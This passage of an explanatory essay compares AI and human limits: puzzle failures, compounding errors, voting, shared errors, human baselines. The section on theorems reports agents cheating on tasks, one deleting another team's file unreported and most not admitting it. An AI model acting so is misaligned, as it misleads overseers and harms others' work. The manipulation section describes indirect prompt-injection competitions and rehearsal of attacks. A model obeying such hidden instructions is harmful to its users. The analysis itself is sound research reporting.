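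That is a better argument, and the River Crossing results support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, so its difficulties had little to do with length. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. However, the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would do under the same conditions. The models had to keep track of the discs' positions while writing out a list of moves, whereas someone playing with real discs can see where they are.

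Marcus gave another answer to the comparison with people in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*: "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." Calculators don't make mistakes in arithmetic, and an ordinary program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, so he thinks a machine supposed to be generally intelligent should do at least as well. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, but that this doesn't excuse a model with gigabytes of it.

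Most of those gigabytes store what the model learned in training, much as a person's long-term memory does, and the model's workspace is the text in front of it. That text had plenty of room for 255 moves, so Marcus is right that lack of memory doesn't explain the models' failures. He is also right that nobody should use a bare language model to move discs if a ten-line program will do it without error. But while comparing a model with an ordinary program helps in choosing a tool, it is a poor test of whether something can reason, since mathematicians would fail it too if they were compared with a calculator at adding up a supermarket bill. And many tasks, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, have no ordinary program to compare with.

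The models that Apple tested are now several generations old. By the time Marcus's article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, one reader had reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. A few months later, other researchers got a small model without special reasoning ability to solve the puzzle with 20 discs.

### Errors that multiply

Small error rates also add up over a long list of moves. Lawsen calculated that a model with a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each token right has about a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

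Yann LeCun has made this into a general argument against language models. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that models which produce one token after another "are doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A later version of the slides, from LeCun (2025), includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". He had admitted in a 2024 interview that this is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts. He has not changed his mind about language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him telling an audience in April 2026 that they are not the future of AI.

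The arithmetic is correct, but it applies just as well to a nurse who prepares 100 doses of medicine and has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Hospitals reduce this risk by having a second nurse check the doses. If the check catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent a dose, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to about 90 per cent.

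Another method is to have three people do each step separately and take the majority answer. That answer is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If each errs with probability e, independently of the others, and any two who err give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.01, that is about 0.0003.

| Method | Error per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
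|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 1% | 37% |
| A check that catches nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority of three independent attempts | 0.03% | 97% |

Engineers have known this for a long time. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts, by having several parts do the same job and taking a majority. (The table assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. Von Neumann allowed for faults in the parts that count them as well.)

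LeCun's formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists this as one of three assumptions, along with a constant error rate and independence. He suggests comparing the formula with a model in which the system can recover. Suppose that at each step a system has a 1 per cent chance of going off course if it is on course, and a 50 per cent chance of getting back if it is off. In the long run it will be off course 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2 per cent, of the time, so the chance that it ends on course settles at about 98 per cent instead of falling to zero. A reasoning model can recover in this way by going back to correct a slip in its working, as can a student who crosses out a line of algebra.

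*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) compares the errors in long chains of reasoning to those in forecasting chaotic systems, where a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Ganguly calls the comparison "illustrative rather than empirical". It is a good comparison in one respect, because weather forecasters face this problem and deal with it by taking new measurements every few hours and starting again from those.

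### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. If each move had a 1 per cent chance of error and errors went uncorrected, the probability of success would be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

They gave every move to a separate run of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each run received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and had to produce the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in those cases. About one short answer in a thousand was wrong, compared with about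 one in ten of those over 700 tokens. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

The mathematics explains why this is affordable. Suppose that a run gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong one. If the winner must lead by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A lead of three would give about a 36 per cent chance of completing a million steps without error, and a lead of four about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only a little more than ten times as much computation. If each run made many moves before the vote, two runs would rarely agree on all of them, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per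 run.

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that the way models improve with size makes it intractable to raise their reliability to scientific standards. Even if they are right about size, there are other ways to improve reliability. Meyerson and colleagues made a small model reliable by dividing up the work and comparing its answers.

This was an easy case in some ways. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a short conventional program could have done the whole job, as they acknowledge. They tested only the ability to carry out a plan, which they distinguish from the ability to devise one. Nobody knows how many important tasks divide into steps this small. Still, the result refutes the claim that a process made of language-model steps must fail once it is long enough.

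### When checking and voting don't work

Voting depends on the voters making different mistakes. Suppose each of three voters still errs 1 per cent of the time, but all three make a tenth of those errors together. The chance of getting through 100 steps then falls from 97 per cent to about 88 per cent. If they share all their errors, it falls to 37 per cent, the same as for a single voter.

Runs of the same model may well share errors. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, it still failed at eight discs, so randomness alone doesn't explain its failures there. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on a trial of 10,000 steps, and the two runs never made an error on the same step. But in the full puzzle, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious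 answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the question for each voter or using different models. People can share mistakes too, for instance if they all learned from the same faulty textbook.

Voting increases the error rate when the most common answer is wrong. If three independent voters each give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 65 per cent of the time. Voting also requires a way to tell whether answers match. It is easy to check whether two runs chose the same disc to move, but two business plans will almost never be identical, so someone has to judge whether they are equivalent.

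Checking depends on recognising mistakes. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a check that catches half the mistakes raises the chance of 100 correct steps from 37 per cent to about 61 per cent, while one that catches nine in ten raises it to about 90 per cent. The check also has to come in time, because discovering that money went to the wrong account does not return it.

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has 17 million lines. If each line had one chance in a million of containing a mistake that nobody could repair, the proof would have had about four chances in a hundred million of being correct. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and the author can try again. Legal advice has no comparable checker. A mistake in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties end up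 in court, whether a lawyer or a language model drafted it.

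## Which limits separate machines from people

Finite memory and accumulating errors affect people as well as language models, and both can get round much of the difficulty with paper, checking and computers. To show that machines are worse off than people, someone has to find a separating limit, which must meet three conditions:

- It is true of the AI system in question.
- It is false of people, or at least much milder in them.
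- It still matters once both have their usual tools.

Most people know today's date, but a language model by itself doesn't, because its training ended some time ago. A model that can read a clock gives the right date, though, so this limit fails the third condition. Multiplying long numbers without paper fails the second condition, since most adults can't do it either. The halting problem also fails the second, unless Penrose is right that the brain uses non-computable physics.

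### One theorem, many failure rates

When someone blames a theorem for an AI failure, you can check the explanation by comparing how often different systems fail. For example, AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, sometimes cheat. Someone might explain this by Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever cheat.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating here means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary while doing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting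 the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so the figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Imprecision of that size can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent.

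Rice's theorem applies equally to all 20 models, so if their failure rates differ widely, the theorem cannot explain the difference. The explanation must involve something that varies between the models, such as their training.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time under the basic instructions and 8.5 per cent under the strictest, which included a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Rice's theorem applies equally under both sets, so it cannot explain the difference.

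This comparison doesn't show that the cheating rate can be reduced to zero. Eight of Kouremetis's models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and stricter wording made four models cheat more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on similar tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. But Rice's theorem wouldn't explain this even if every model cheated, because the theorem allows a particular program to be honest every time.

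People cheat as well, of course. None of these tests included human participants, so they don't show whether cheating separates machines from people.

### Errors that copies and models share

If an engineer copies a model exactly and turns off the randomness in its choice of words, every copy should give the same answer to the same question. If that answer is wrong, ten thousand copies will all make the same mistake. This limit comes from copying, so it doesn't apply to people, who can't be copied.

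When a model's output is sampled randomly, whether two runs make the same mistake depends on the kind of mistake. In the trial by Meyerson and colleagues, two runs of one model never made an error on the same move, but those errors were mostly slips. A falsehood the model learned in training would tend to appear in every run.

Retraining a model with different random choices does little to make its errors independent of the original's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, trained the same way with different random seeds. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. The average correlation between different models was 0.24.

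In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have given 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

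Faulty questions may explain part of this. If the answer key is wrong, good models and good students will all give the same "wrong" answer. But wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain results like those of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was lower than the best single model's score of 90.5 per cent.

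Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted correlations of this kind into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes on tasks of this kind.

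Kohli also found that a panel of ten human judges was worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This is the most direct evidence that shared errors separate machines from people, but it has two weaknesses. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 that each item had received, instead of following particular people from item to item. Kohli also took the label that most of the 100 people chose as the right answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct, and this makes people look more independent than they are.

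People do share mistakes. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) reports that psychologists have described more than 200 biases, many of which occur in much the same way across many situations. For instance, people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did, a comparison that doesn't depend on who decides the right answer.

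Mixing models from different companies is less helpful than it sounds. Suppose two checkers each accept a fraction p of the false claims they see, and the correlation between their errors is r. Then they both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + r · p(1 − p).

If two models each err 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both err together 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 this rises to 9.8 per cent, and with 0.26 to 8.2 per cent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Correlation accounts for only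 about half of these shared mistakes, so a fall of this size lowers the share by roughly one percentage point, whereas the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs of models.

Shared errors probably separate machines from people, and a panel of models is a weaker safeguard than its size suggests. No theorem shows that different models must have so many errors in common. Companies could train them on more varied material, but at present models seem to share more of their errors as they become more accurate.

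### Manipulation

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions an attacker has hidden there, such as an order to send someone's files to a stranger. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which made their task easier than it often is in real life. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent of attempts.

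Every model was vulnerable, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. In another contest, held by Gray Swan in November 2026, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 per cent of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 per cent. Again, an explanation that applies equally to all models can't account for such large differences. The competition's organisers found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

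People are easy to deceive too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that between about 9 and 20 per cent of people fall for fake emails in controlled simulations, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a click rate as high as 46.67 per cent for fake emails that AI agents wrote. The first paper also found that AI agents handling email can fail more than 97 per cent of the time. That figure is a worst case, because the instructions were chosen to make the agents fail, while the human figures are closer to averages.

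What attackers can do to a model and not to a person is rehearse. Suppose that each attempt on a model has a 0.3 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 95 per cent. The model does not normally become suspicious after the first 999 attempts, because each one starts a new conversation. Once the attacker has found a message that works, it may also work on other copies of the model. It may even work on other models: in the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models carried over to others 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

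A swindler can send the same email to a thousand people and expect some of them to fall for it. But he can't practise on a thousand copies of one particular finance director, as an attacker can with an AI model, and she will probably ring the police long before his thousandth attempt. This difference remains when the person and the model both have their usual tools, such as spam filters and limits on who may transfer money, although these reduce the damage. The model's developer can also watch for repeated attempts and block them.

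Changing the colours of a photograph by amounts too small for people to notice can make an image recognition model misclassify it. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), studies comparing people with models on altered images have generally found systematic differences, even when people could look for as long as they liked.

But machine vision doesn't have to differ so much from human vision, because this kind of vulnerability depends on a model's design. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) tested a model that looks at each image at several resolutions. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In preliminary results, the changes that fooled the model often affected people in the same way. Both the model and most people classified an altered picture of a house as a road,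 and an altered picture of the sea looked to people like a mountain.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

We assume that a person who can prove difficult theorems can also count the letters in a word, but it is unsafe to infer that a language model can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 could write fluent essays but miscounted the Ds in its own name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but only about four in River Crossing before making a mistake.

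Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself, and you can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Two models often accepted both. Hardly any adult would do this with 61 and 72. But the models had to give an immediate yes or no, and they tended to say yes too often. Some of the 15 models were also far smaller than the leading ones, with as few as 1.7 billion parameters.

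"Easy" here means easy for people, whose abilities are also very uneven. Korteling and colleagues point out that tying a shoelace involves millions of signals from the muscles, eyes and inner ear. People do it without thinking, because evolution has been improving that kind of skill for many millions of years. Yet they struggle with arithmetic that a cheap calculator does instantly. If "easy" meant easy for a calculator, people would seem to have strange gaps in their abilities.

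Korteling and colleagues also complain that people keep redefining intelligence as "those things that only humans can do". Anyone who collects machine failures in this way is bound to find a difference. But the uneven abilities of models also matter in practice. People decide whom to trust with what by drawing on a lifetime's experience of which human skills go together, and that experience is a poor guide to what a language model can do.

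Tools and longer reasoning remove some of the gaps, including those in counting letters and moving discs. Developers close individual gaps as they notice them, but users can't easily tell where the remaining ones are. Gray Swan's results are uneven too. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions but cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

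### Learning from a few examples

A twelve-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly a hundred thousand times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child has also spent twelve years seeing and handling things, with a brain that evolution prepared for learning language, and because Llama 3 covers far more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any twelve-year-old. Even with these differences, the child learned to talk from far fewer words than Llama 3 was trained on.

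No theorem shows that a machine must need more examples than a child. Suzuki and colleagues proved that learning without any assumptions can take exponentially many examples, but this applies to children too. Children must therefore have better assumptions (a better inductive bias), and engineers may be able to build something similar into machines.

The gap is much smaller once training is over. If you explain the rules of an invented card game to a current model, it can usually suggest a legal move straight away. But what it learns this way normally lasts only while the explanation remains in the text it is processing. Using a model does not ordinarily change the numbers set during training, so the next conversation starts from the same point as the last.

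The usual remedy is to let the model keep notes, much as someone with severe amnesia might. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preference for morning phone calls, but less well for skills that people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words. A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines can hear which part is worn, but she couldn't teach this to a new colleague with a note.

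Developers can train a model further on new examples, but this can damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since the late 1980s. People also forget a good deal of what they learn, as Korteling and colleagues note, though learning one skill doesn't usually make someone worse at an unrelated one.

For jobs in which people improve with practice, the inability to keep learning meets all three conditions. It is a property of present AI designs, brains keep learning for decades, and nobody has proved that computers can't do the same.

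### Knowing when one doesn't know

A good doctor who doesn't recognise a rash will send the patient to a specialist. A model that named a disease anyway would be more dangerous than one that knew less medicine but admitted when it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues showed that a system can abstain when it is unsure. Hallucination rates measured by Artificial Analysis show how much models already differ in doing so.

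One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often it repeats its answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which used 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer consistently. All four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong. The sample is small and some of the questions may be faulty, but consistency is not enough to show that an answer is right.

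Gorbett and colleagues trained *probes*, simple statistical tests that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1 per cent of false claims, compared with 13.3 per cent for the models' own answers. So a model's internal activity sometimes contains information about the truth that is missing from its answer.

They also used the probes' confidence to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. Given one such claim and a true claim that the models had accepted, the method ranked the false one as more suspicious 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A detector trained on labelled examples managed 82 per cent. On unfamiliar kinds of claim, performance fell to between 64 and 66 per cent.

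Human self-knowledge is far from perfect. Psychologists have documented overconfidence for decades, and Frege was confident of his axioms until Russell showed him that they were inconsistent. The contradiction Chalmers described arises for any person or machine that is completely certain of its own soundness. But people do have some ability to notice that they have never heard of someone, and so to avoid making up a birthday for that person.

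DeepSeek-V3 failed to abstain when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday in 2025. The low hallucination rates of some models in 2026 suggest that the gap between people and models is closing, at least where developers train models to abstain. Those rates come from a different test, so they don't show how fast the gap is closing. To find out whether any gap remains, someone would have to give people and models the same questions and let both decline to answer.

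### Whether mathematics can model a brain

All the differences so far are matters of degree or of current engineering. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim a difference of principle in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out, their argument is roughly:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.
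3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and that averages can't describe without losing information. They conclude that no statistical model can fit the data such a system produces. Unlike the arguments from finite memory, this argument at least starts from a claimed difference between brains and computers.

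Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects that the second premise goes beyond their evidence. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To establish impossibility, they would also have to prove that no other type exists, and they haven't. Rapaport concludes that they have shown, at most, that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He also points out that the experts they cite on complex systems disagree with them, describing such systems as algorithmic and denying that they are incomprehensible.

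Practical impossibility would still matter, because engineers can't use mathematics that nobody has invented. So Rapaport's objection to the third premise is more damaging. He distinguishes *emulating* a brain, or reproducing how it works in detail, from *simulating* what it does by any method that gets the same results. Human-level AI needs only simulation. It also doesn't have to match any particular person, since people's abilities vary and it only has to fall within their range.

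A machine can reproduce a kind of behaviour without being able to predict a particular instance of it. Meteorologists can't predict next year's storms, but their computer models produce storms that look and behave like real ones. Similarly, a machine can hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what you will say next.

Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AI meant to replace people at complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Under the substitution test, human drivers would fail this standard too, since they don't make exact predictions and nobody has proved that any of them is safe. As Rapaport suggests, it is more sensible to ask whether self-driving cars would have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

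Landgrebe and Smith also treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and argue that nobody could sample adequate training material for it. Since then, language models have learned from samples of text to converse about nearly anything. They could deny that this is mastery. But nobody built these language models by modelling the brain, and the remaining mistakes don't show that a model of the brain is what they lack.

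### Limits that hold people back

People also have limits that machines don't. Korteling and colleagues note that people can hold very little in mind at once, read and calculate slowly, can't do two demanding mental tasks at the same time, and forget much of what they learn. People also get tired. A nurse is more likely to make a mistake at the end of a night shift than at the beginning, while a model that starts afresh with each patient doesn't tire as the night goes on.

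Reading speed matters a great deal in some jobs. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through a formal proof of 17 million lines. Lean can check the proof, so nobody has to read it all. A lawyer who has to compare a thousand contracts by the next morning has no such checker.

The best tool for the lawyer may be a language model, so whether her slow reading still matters depends on whether her usual tools include one. Similarly, some weaknesses of models matter less if a person is available to help. Copying also lets corrections spread quickly. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can update every copy the same day, whereas a hospital that changes a procedure has to retrain its staff one by one.

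| Candidate | Does it separate machines from people? | What kind of limit is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared by exact copies | Yes, though random slips may differ between runs | A consequence of copying |
| Errors shared by different models | Probably, as a matter of degree | Present designs; seems to grow with accuracy |
| Manipulation | People are vulnerable too, but attackers can rehearse on a model | Present designs for the rates; copying for the rehearsal |
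| Failing easy questions and passing hard ones | Yes, by human standards of what is easy | Present designs; individual gaps are closing |
| Needing huge amounts of training data | Yes in training, much less within a conversation | Present designs |
| Not learning from experience after training | Yes, for skills that notes can't capture | Present designs |
| Not knowing when one doesn't know | Partly; people are often overconfident | A gap that seems to be closing |
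| The brain as a system no mathematics can model | Not shown | A claim of impossibility without a proof |
| Fatigue, slow reading and small working memory | Yes, in the machines' favour | Human biology; tools help with some tasks |

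## How to measure human performance for comparison

Many of the comparisons so far lacked human data. Apple's researchers didn't ask people to try the puzzles that the models failed to solve, and Gray Swan didn't test how often office workers cheat. Finding out whether a model is above or below human level requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of specified people on the same task under stated conditions.

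"Human level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people are being measured and under what conditions, including how much time, training and help they get. An average adult, a trained accountant, the best accountant in the country and a whole firm of accountants would make different numbers of mistakes in the same tax return. Any of them would probably make more mistakes if they had ten minutes instead of a day, lacked their usual software, or weren't being paid to be careful.

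### Four human scores for the same questions

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions matter when people answer questions about pictures. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to 100 people online. Some pictures stayed on screen for only 80 milliseconds, about enough to get the gist of a scene, while others stayed until the participant moved on. Participants saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it.

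| Time with the picture | Question shown first? | Correct, all ten benchmarks | Correct, V* benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% | 48.0% |
| 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% | 47.8% |
| As long as they liked | No | 75.8% | 51.7% |
| As long as they liked | Yes | 81.0% | 60.6% |

Twenty AI models answered the same questions. Thirteen of them did better than the people in the first row, but only six of those thirteen also did better than the people in the last row. The remaining seven are above or below human level depending on how long people could look and whether they knew what to look for.

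Guessing makes the difference between the rows look smaller than it is. If people know the answer to a fraction k of the questions and toss a coin for the rest, they will get k + (1 − k)/2 right. A score of 81 per cent then means they knew 62 per cent of the answers, and a score of 66.9 per cent means they knew about 34 per cent.

Careless participants can also lower the human score. If one person in ten clicked at random, an average of 81 per cent would fall to about 78. Kang and colleagues therefore included eight attention checks. Of the 100 participants, 84 passed all eight, and none failed more than two.

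A team would do better than its average member, but perhaps not by much. If five people each had an 81 per cent chance of answering any question right, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. But people tend to miss the same questions. Between four and nine people saw each question under each condition, and even in the easiest condition the majority was wrong on at least 71 of the 960 questions, so it was right on at most 93 per cent of them.

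Many of the questions that people got wrong were about small details in large pictures, which is what V* tests. The paper that introduced V* reported human accuracy of almost 99 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent in the table. Both figures may be correct, because participants in the new study could not enlarge the pictures, and Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see. They recommend showing people the question first and letting them take their time, because this is closest to how researchers usually test models, but they warn that the resulting score is not an upper limit on human performance.

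Most benchmark papers don't give readers enough information to make such allowances. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for questions about pictures, and 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications the participants had and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they summarise the human results differently from the model's, for instance by comparing the model's average score with the best human score, they should justify the choice. A developer with no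 human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

### Weak and strong opponents

Collins (2024) wrote in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* that "the AI has an easy job" in many studies where it outperforms people. He gives the example of a 2023 study in which Ayers and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. Independent raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the doctors'.

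The doctors were replying to strangers on the internet, probably in a spare few minutes. Their scores are poor evidence of how well they would advise a patient in their own surgery. But someone who would otherwise have asked the forum is choosing between those two sources of advice, and for that person the comparison is a fair one. (The model is long out of date, so the figures say little about AI now.)

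Jaffe and Sherburn used a much stronger human comparison group for *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well a model chooses and interprets experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, many of them from leading laboratories. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, all with the same time and computing limits and the same AI coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 still used its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline.

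Using the best attempt makes the standard depend on how many people try. If each expert has a 30 per cent chance of reaching some score, the chance that at least one reaches it is 51 per cent with two experts and 83 per cent with five. The experts also had to design their experiments without AI assistance, so the result does not show how much better an expert and a model would do together.

Time limits can matter as much as expertise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in AI models. The best methods from AI agents beat the researchers' ideas. This is good evidence about what people can do in a day, but eight hours is a short time for research, so it is weak evidence about what they could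 do in a month.

### Competence and performance

A person can fail a test of something they know. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". By contrast, someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

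Firestone, a psychologist, argues that people who compare humans with machines should take the same care as those who study infants. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, apparently because they can't control their hands very well.

Lampinen's study of nested sentences illustrates the same problem in AI research. In "The boy that the dogs near the gates chase runs away", the verb "runs" has to agree with "boy", although "dogs" and "gates" are closer to it. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no introduction to the task. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples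 first, in 2023, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*).

Millière and Rathkopf call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that a model which fails a test must lack the ability the test was meant to measure, when something else may have caused the failure. For instance, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence the model treats as more probable. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gave better results. A model, like many people, may be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

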